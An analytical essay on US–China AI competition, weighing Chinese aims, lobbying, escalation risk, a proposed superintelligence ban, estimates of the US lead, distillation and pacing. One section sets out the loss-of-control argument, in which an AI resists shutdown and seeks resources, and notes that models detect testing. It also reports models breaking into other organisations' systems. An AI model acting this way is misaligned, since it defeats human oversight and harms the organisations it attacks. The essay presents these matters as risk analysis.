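Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to speed up manufacturing, drug discovery, health care and government services, and aren't aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI). In June, he called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). By his account, China's AI industry is running several races of its own: to make models cheaper to run, to get more people using them, and to build them into cars, drones and robots.

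Chinese policy documents mostly fit this account. The headline goals of the 2017 national plan concern the size of China's AI industry and its rank in the world. Chan says that a newer programme, AI Plus, is meant to spread the technology through industry and public services. The latest Five-Year Plan and a new $138 billion state venture capital fund both give priority to "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. But the 2017 plan set a goal of first place by 2030, so China isn't indifferent to winning.

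China's AI spending is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each. A government that believed AGI was close and decisive would presumably try harder to close that gap. But Chan attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital, and companies can't spend money on advanced chips they aren't able to buy. Low spending may therefore reflect these constraints more than China's goals.

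Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 chips is better evidence. After Washington allowed their sale to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying any. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin cites remarks by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had sold none. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would have let its developers buy the chips, but Beijing seems to have cared more about building up its own chipmakers.

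That programme is also the best evidence against Chan's thesis, as he himself reports it. He calls the effort to make China self-sufficient in chips "Manhattan Project-like", and the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American controls. Chinese-made chips had 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. Chinese factories aim to raise output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within a year or two. Those chips could run factory robots or train a superintelligence. DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI, and the Chinese army and security services have long wanted AI for their own purposes.

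In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that the rivalry still lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. This point is already weaker, because China proposed export controls on its own AI technology in October, the same month the paper came out.

The obvious reply is that a state can race without naming the goal. If Chinese companies build good general-purpose models for factories, hackers can use them too, whatever the planners intended. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, told another House hearing that "we are in a race". Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports his reason: AI would transform every industry, battlefield and government. That reason would hold even if Beijing were not pursuing AGI. China's aims can also change. Aschenbrenner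 expected the Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI eventually, and if it did so in 2028, it would have the new chip factories to use.

Chan still wants the United States to keep its lead in frontier models and to keep the strictest chip controls. His evidence is mainly about what would happen if the United States slowed down. Chinese companies would keep catching up, but the Chinese state is unlikely to be racing towards superintelligence already and only waiting for a chance to overtake the Americans.

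### No finish line

Other critics accept that the countries are competing but doubt that a lead in models can become lasting dominance. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, traces the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defined it as enough for "complete world domination". The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes Wang's objection that Chinese developers are behind, but not by years, and would probably reach superintelligence soon after an American company did. Unless the advantage were decisive immediately, he argues, the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Wang prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", which also depends on power stations, factories and companies that know how to use the technology.

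Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, makes the same case with more figures. He argues that AGI would be a set of constantly changing products that competitors can copy. Among users of Cursor, a popular programming tool, the leading model changed almost every month in 2025. By his estimate, Chinese models released in early 2026 came within a few per cent of the best American ones, at about a tenth of the price. Once good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage goes to whoever uses them best. China installs 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots and, by Graylin's account, adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. American energy developers often wait years to connect a new power source to the grid.

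Armies face a similar delay. Graylin says that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for its most sensitive networks. According to reports he cites, planners of recent operations against Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already 20 months old. A lead of a few months at the frontier does little for a military that gets the model a year later. But the delay is procedural, and a government that felt threatened could shorten it.

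Bauschard asks people who fear a Chinese lead to specify what China would lead in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories and phones. He thinks a lead becomes dangerous when it lets one side do something that the other can't detect, counter or recover from, such as disabling the other side's weapons through a cyberattack. This standard is useful because it distinguishes a small lead on a benchmark from a military threat.

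Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen apply a similar standard to American strategy in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. They argue that gaps between great powers matter only if they are large enough to undermine American security, and that nuclear weapons already protect the United States from attack. They expect several centres of AI power to coexist, and they would put economic strength ahead of arms. Although they reject the idea of a decisive race, they do not favour a slowdown. They want lighter regulation and more data centres, and they think the United States should try to lead the world in AI.

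Much of this reasoning depends on nuclear deterrence surviving. If AI could find every submarine and stop every missile, as Aschenbrenner expects, Lonergan and Jensen's confidence would be misplaced. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Rendall and colleagues, who report his view, doubt that anyone can settle the matter in advance, and compare people guessing at a superintelligence's methods to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

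Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute points out that the nuclear comparison can support either side of the debate over whether AI is a race. Who built the bomb first mattered a great deal during the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany or Japan had done so. During the Cold War, being second or third mattered much less. He says AI is a race if it will be a greater weapon than the bomb and if the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival.

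Aschenbrenner's best reply is that the doubters are extrapolating from ordinary software. Followers have stayed close while humans did the research. If AI takes over the research, a few months' lead might grow instead of shrinking, and the immediately decisive advantage that Wang treats as an exception would become the normal case. Nobody has observed this, so neither the short American nuclear monopoly nor the closeness of today's models can rule it out. A more modest reply is that being ahead at a given moment can still help in a contest without a finish line, for example by giving defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same tools.

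### Who gains from race talk

American politicians often learn about AI from people who sell it. *When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. Transformer, which Hashim edits, published an account of the findings.

In an early example, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, that restricting facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. The department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The day after Trump's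 inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essays, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres.

Some evidence suggests that the message works. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Responsible Statecraft, said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their tone when he mentions China, and start saying that American companies must succeed. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses linked freedom from regulation to American values and that several senators then took up the theme. The senators may already have held this view, so the sequence doesn't prove that the witnesses persuaded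 them. By May 2025 both parties were using the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a hearing at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of beating China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he argues that American actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story that China is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Another of his articles is titled *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

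"Almost entirely" is probably too strong. Transformer itself dates American fears to China's 2017 national plan, which was real and openly ambitious. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of earlier research, attributes the framing largely to officials and policy commentators who treat AI as a national security issue. Companies seem to have amplified an existing fear and directed it towards policies that suited them.

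People who stand to gain from a claim may also be right, as an arms manufacturer who warns of an invasion may be. The lobbying study grants that some of the people it describes sincerely believe what they say, and race talk is used to support opposing policies. At a conference in September 2025, described in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, whose company AMD makes such chips, accepted controls on the best ones but wanted American technology to spread around the world. Both speakers presented positions that suited their businesses as good for America. At least one of them was wrong, and their motives can't show why.

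Nearly everyone in this debate, including the critics, has an interest in it, and that alone does not discredit their claims. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that people in China had used its models in covert campaigns to influence American debates about AI. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) connects this with local opposition to data centres, which OpenAI needs. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded research groups that helped persuade the Biden administration that AGI could be decisive.

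Checking particular statements is more useful. Alexandr Wang's claim about Chinese spending may have referred to government money, but private investment has since been far higher in the United States, according to Chan's figures. Another check is to compare what a company publishes with what it lobbies for, as Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, did after Amodei's second essay appeared in November. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Bullock said that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. He liked the essay but predicted that the company would still oppose strong bills, though he said he would love to be wrong.

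### How talk of a race can start one

Even a mistaken belief in a race can create one if both sides act on it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly including around Taiwan, and each response justifies the next. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories, and the Biden administration restricted chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. Chan says these measures alarmed the Chinese state and accelerated its chip programme. He thinks the controls slow Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term.

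A large American lead could also frighten Beijing into acting early, even if Washington sees that lead as a safety cushion. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be an extraordinary risk if the AI inside them looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most tempted to attack if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Fear that the rival would gain a decisive advantage could prompt an attack even if that fear was mistaken.

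The chronology weakens this argument. Beijing set out in 2014 to become a leader in every major part of the chip industry by 2030, years before the American controls. David Edelman, who worked on cyber diplomacy in the Obama administration, said on the Brookings podcast that politicians on both sides exploit race talk, but that racing is "more baked into the dynamic in China". American policy has probably made China's effort faster and more determined, but gentler language in Washington wouldn't necessarily slow it down now.

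### The Chinese charge of containment

Chinese commentators see less difference between Trump and Amodei than Americans do. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), experts say that both American camps want to contain China's AI and preserve American technological dominance. The article appeared on 16 September in Global Times, a state-run newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily.

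Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thinks officials want to keep American supremacy and companies want to stop their Chinese rivals from catching up. "No company will actually slow down," he said, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an international trade academy, blamed zero-sum thinking, saying Americans expect others to treat them as they would treat others. He warned that this thinking would split the world's AI supply chain. Qi also quotes Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, as saying fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper AI governance.

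All of this matches official policy, as expected from the outlet, so it is better evidence of how Beijing wants the dispute to be seen than of the range of Chinese opinion. Part of the charge is accurate, since Amodei does want the largest possible lead and tighter chip controls, and Bessent wants to keep advanced chips from China. Qi also cites House Speaker Mike Johnson's remark that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium. Some scholars outside the dispute use similar language. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the controls as raising the cost of AI development in China and argues that Chinese firms responded with models that need less compute.

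The claims about motive are harder to accept. The July attack on Hugging Face gave American executives a reason to worry that was unrelated to China. Washington has also loosened its chip controls at times, which fits poorly with trying to contain China. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic said in November it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model's goals match its developer's). Six weeks is a short delay, but it is more than Ma predicted. Still, a Chinese official who believes these claims about motive will see an American offer to slow down together as another way to hold China back.

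### A victory nobody controls

People who want to ban superintelligence have little in common with Lonergan and Jensen. They tend to agree with Aschenbrenner about how powerful it would be, but they deny that the country that built it would be in control.

Their argument starts from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's behaviour and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores measure only behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. Frontier models can also often tell when someone is testing them. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a system with the wrong goals that was much cleverer than its makers might take the resources and prevent the switching off, even if it hated no one.

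Rendall and colleagues list loss of control over AI as the third risk of a race, after being overtaken and starting a war. Nobody knows how likely it is. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes the danger worse because it shortens the time for safety research, draws money away from it and encourages secrecy.

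They also respond to Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of an American lead on safety. The plan assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then persuade or force China to accept its rules. It also assumes that whoever governed the United States at the time would care enough about safety to slow down. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration, and add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

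Fear of losing might lead officials to gamble even if they understood the danger. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments in a race might tolerate a 10 per cent or higher chance of losing control. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Wang also told Trump that America must win the AI war, which is another reason not to infer too much from a person's interests.

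Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an American slowdown cut the chance of losing control of AI from 20 per cent to 10, but raised the chance of China getting a controllable superintelligence first from 10 per cent to 30. Slowing down would then be worthwhile if losing control were more than twice as bad as a Chinese victory. Someone who expects a loss of control to cause human extinction would readily accept that trade, but someone who thinks developers will probably keep control, and who fears a permanent dictatorship, would not. Bauschard complains that Amodei avoids this comparison by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that the same systems would obey Beijing.

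Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have turned the case against superintelligence into a bill. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates its introduction to 3 September 2026, and the sponsors unveiled legislation again on 23 September. They cited the Hugging Face attack, as well as incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems. The bill would:

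- permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence;
- pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place;
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies;
- commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements, work with allies and export controls.

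The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described superintelligence in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that could match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Edelman thinks some form of AGI arguably already exists, so this wording might outlaw products already on sale. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both descriptions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, whatever their general intelligence.

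Some employees of the leading companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and Trump opposes much milder rules.

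Amodei rejects a ban partly because he believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. In his second essay, he suggests that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks that is too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, object to any system of approving models one at a time. They argue that regulators can't reliably tell what a model might become capable of, so official approval could make a dangerous model look safe. Their objection is also a problem for a ban, since somebody has to decide when a system falls under it.

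The most serious objection to the bill is that the American ban would take effect before any agreement with China existed. The bill's supporters can answer that an uncontrollable system would be no safer if Americans built it. That is true if control is impossible, but if control is only difficult, the ban would give up the chance that a careful American developer succeeds in building a controllable system before a careless Chinese developer tries. Supporters can also answer that China may not be trying to build such a system, but Beijing could change its aims.

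Rendall and colleagues accept the danger but are cautious about a ban. They expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make even a worldwide ban harder to enforce each year. They suggest that steering development towards systems that help defenders may be more feasible, but say researchers still need to work out whether this can be done.

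## How large the American lead is, and what slowing down would do to it

How much a slowdown would weaken the US strategic position depends on how far ahead American developers are and how much of that lead they would lose. Published estimates of the lead range from almost nothing to about nine months, and estimates of the American advantage in compute range from 3.5:1 to 50:1. Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things.

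### Months behind

The usual measure of the American lead is how long ago an American model first performed as well as today's best Chinese model. The blogger scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. It is harder to estimate because it depends on the chips and staff they will have, but it matters more for a slowdown. If Chinese developers rely partly on American work, a backward-looking gap of seven months could take them longer than seven months to close once American developers stopped.

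Epoch AI measures the backward-looking gap with an index that combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. Since 2023, an American model has always had the top score, and Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Some of that variation comes from release dates, since the measured gap drops as soon as a strong Chinese model comes out.

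The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had compared the model with the newest American ones, but on CAISI's tests, some of them private, it did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It came close to the best American models in mathematics but did worse in abstract reasoning, software and cybersecurity. Private tests are harder to prepare for, which is a reason to take CAISI's lower result seriously. CAISI also said the gap was widening, but an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed no change.

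By contrast, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 declared the performance gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, identifies this as the gap on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The gap was 17 per cent in 2023.

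Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a percentage difference means little. The top models scored roughly 1,500 at the time, so a 2.7 per cent lead was about 40 points, enough for the leader's answer to win about 56 per cent of the votes. People asking everyday questions may find two models almost equally good even if one is far better at long programming jobs. Stanford's figure is reasonable evidence that users saw little difference, but it can't be converted into a lead in months.

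Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It compared the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that the models could complete with a 50% success rate. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this roughly compares the two countries, but it leaves out any closed Chinese models. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, also calculated that open models were improving faster, with task length doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones.

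The gap seems to have grown after that. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that late in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. It suggests the gap could reach nine months. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models, so new American releases don't account for all of the difference.

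All these comparisons are based on models that outsiders can use. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models internal for months, whereas Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. For this reason, a ChinaTalk writer adds two months to the American lead, as a personal estimate. On a fair reading of the evidence from 2026, the lead is seven months by public release, or about nine counting internal models.

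### How much compute each side has

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written in October for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the ratio at 16 to 1. ChinaTalk says IFP's figure compares the top American developers with the Chinese ones, including the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, while 80,000 Hours says it compares the two countries.

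The ratio between the two countries' total compute overstates the advantage one American company has when training one model. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* starts from a smaller American advantage of five to one, and says it would produce a lead of only three to six months because both countries divide their chips among many AI companies and non-AI uses. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. That is hard to reconcile with IFP's ratio of 16 to one, as ChinaTalk describes it. China has at least as many serious developers as the United States, so the combined ratio could hardly be 16 if each American company had only 3.5 times its counterpart's compute. The estimates probably cover different companies and dates.

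The American lead is largest in production. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. China owns far more computing power than it makes because it obtains American chips, which will supply about two-thirds of its AI compute by the end of 2027.

China has other resources, but they don't obviously make up for the shortage. Qian considers several in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but needs advanced chips to turn that power into useful compute. It has many excellent researchers, yet of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. Its surveillance data is little help in training a general model, and developers in both countries train mostly on data from the same Western internet. Qian suspects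 that no lead would feel large enough to Washington. Nobody she asked there had a clear answer about how large a lead would be enough.

### How the follower keeps up

IFP estimates that a 16-to-1 compute advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about half that. Part of the explanation is what ChinaTalk calls drafting, after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. A follower can copy methods the leader has already tested, buy training data months later for a fraction of the original price, hire people who know what worked, steal secrets, or distil the leader's models.

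Distillation has become more valuable because American companies have changed how they train models. They now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A model trained this way may try a problem many times before it succeeds, and the failed attempts use compute too. A trailing company that can buy worked solutions from the finished model avoids much of that computation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that such a company can also choose its questions to target the skills it wants.

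DeepSeek tested distillation on its own models. It trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. IFP used DeepSeek's experiments, among other evidence, to estimate that copying American models lets Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours compares that to giving them four times as many chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

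The estimate is uncertain, partly because teaching a small model what a larger one already knows is easier than catching up at the frontier. The 6.5 months would also explain almost all of the difference between the predicted lead and the observed one, which leaves little room for anything else Chinese developers do well. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve models only so much and that Chinese researchers have published genuine innovations. ChinaTalk replies that there is little reason to expect companies with less compute to find better methods faster, and that good Chinese ideas spread to American companies too.

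Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that data from frontier models gives a new model a very good start in reasoning but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. ByteDance may provide a test because its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The reported reasons were that distilling could anger the White House and that copying could narrow the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance pull ahead. If ByteDance keeps up with its Chinese rivals under this ban, the 6.5-month estimate is probably too high.

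Even if distillation stopped, developers who are behind would still benefit from following the leaders, because knowing that something can be done is often a large part of learning how to do it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model in the same way.

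### The copying campaigns and the defences

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Toner (2026) summarised the evidence for a Senate committee, citing more than 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps with little supervision.

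The campaigns Anthropic reported in September were much larger. Five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba collected over 151 million of these, focusing on software engineering and long tasks. Xiaomi harvested its customers' coding sessions. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

The number of messages doesn't measure how much the copying helped. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert argues that the February campaigns probably had a very mixed effect. Much distillation is routine work, such as cleaning up existing data, which many models can do. He also notes that nobody outside these companies knows how much other use went undetected.

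OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about attempts to distil their models, according to a Bloomberg report that Fudan University cites. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use software to flag suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures reduce the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost the company 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 per cent.

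These are the companies' own early figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to get around the new defences. Grey-market resellers in China already sell access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding ability is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the code and the commands the model runs. A follower can train on these and check the results by running tests.

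### What cutting compute would cost

ChinaTalk's December 2026 article considers two ways of slowing down, one of which is to limit what companies put into research, for example by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate the work. The article concludes that the United States would lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it.

IFP's figures allow a rough check (author's arithmetic, not IFP's). Suppose that each doubling of the compute ratio adds the same number of months to the lead:

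$$L = \frac{\ln R}{g}$$

Here $L$ is the lead in months from compute alone, $R$ is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and $g$ is a constant. A ratio of 16 and a lead of 13 months give $g = \ln 16 / 13 \approx 0.213$ a month. Each halving of American compute then shortens the lead by $\ln 2 / g$, or 3.25 months.

The time China gains by drafting behind the United States still has to be subtracted from the lead. One assumption is that this gain is always 6.5 months, and another is that it is always half the lead. Both match today's gap, but they give different results once the United States slows down.

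| American compute used | Ratio to China | Lead from compute alone | Lead if drafting is worth a fixed 6.5 months | Lead if drafting wins back half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | about 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 0 | 3.25 months |

Using only a quarter of American compute would therefore either eliminate the lead or halve it, depending on how drafting works. The fixed assumption fails at ratios below 4 to 1, where it implies that China would overtake the United States by copying American models, because copying can't take a follower past the model it copies. But some benefits of following, such as stolen methods and cheap old datasets, wouldn't shrink immediately. The real figure is probably between the two columns, and closer to the last one as the lead gets small.

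Under this formula, American developers who permanently used only half their compute would lose a few months of their lead and then keep the rest, provided that compute kept growing equally fast on both sides. The formula also assumes that both countries have equally good methods. If having fewer chips for experiments slowed American companies' search for new methods, the loss would be larger.

The laws that American states have passed so far would shorten the American lead far less than any of this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that rules on testing, disclosure and whistleblowers, and somewhat stricter ones later, would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training. That would cut a 10 to 1 advantage to about 9.8 to 1, a loss of about three days by the formula above.

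Serious pacing proposals would cut the compute spent on improving models by much more than half. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, once AI can fully automate software engineering, companies might have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish. That leaves 5 per cent for improving models. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities about as much as another 5 per cent would, making the effective total 10 per cent. If, for illustration, a company now spends half its compute on improving models, this would be a fivefold cut. A compute ratio of 16 to 1 would fall to 3.2 to 1, and the lead from compute alone would fall to about 5.5 months. The lead would survive only if drafting also shrank.

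The AI Futures Project puts the current American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped completely, because Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy. It thinks the United States could use that year and then speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

### Holding finished models back

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model, to test it. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, since capabilities inside the companies grow as fast as before. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would get access to it six months later and lose much of what they gain from distillation, so the real gap might hold or even widen.

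Delaying releases would make the American lead look smaller at first. Epoch dates models by release, so a sudden six-month delay could cut the seven-month lead it measures to about one month before the lack of new American models slowed Chinese developers. Politicians who watched the index could easily conclude that the policy had failed. The delay also wouldn't stop theft or gossip, and keeping powerful models inside companies for longer would give spies more time to steal them before release.

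American companies would lose some revenue by selling older models. ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. Customers who don't trust a Chinese supplier, for example, might stay with the older American model.

### Spending less without falling behind

Parrack argues that the United States' real advantage is in compute, where it leads by years, and that it could give up part of its lead in models and still be safe. Doubling compute less than doubles the speed of research, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He estimates that a developer with 3.5 times a competitor's compute would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good, which is roughly the square root of 3.5.

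By that rule, an American company could cut the compute it uses for research to twice its Chinese counterpart's compute and still work about 1.4 times as fast (author's arithmetic). It would have more than 40 per cent of its compute left for safety, security and customers. The United States as a whole would also keep its advantage in using AI. Parrack calculates that if China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China to run AI in its economy and armed forces.

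He adds that pacing might not slow development much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and some of those setbacks came from safety failures. A steadier pace might avoid them. This is plausible for accidents caused by haste, though a slower company could still have a training run fail.

The history of the gap is the main reason for doubt. If American companies worked nearly twice as fast and kept the benefits, their lead should have grown steadily, yet Epoch estimates that China has been about seven months behind on average since 2023. China may have gained much of the benefit by drafting behind them. Parrack counts security as part of the case for pacing, because pacing would give developers time to protect their weights and methods. His argument is much stronger if they use the time for that.

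One of three objections Parrack raises to his own argument is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies remained divided. That would remove much of the advantage a single American company has over a single Chinese one, but perhaps not all of it. Hindustan Times reports that each of the American technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. But those companies also use their chips for other businesses, and American developers who wanted to combine forces in response would have to deal with antitrust law.

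Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States was slowing down. The compute ratio would then shrink as well, and each halving would shorten the lead by another few months. In the formula, losing half the ratio to smuggling has the same effect as voluntarily giving up half of American compute.

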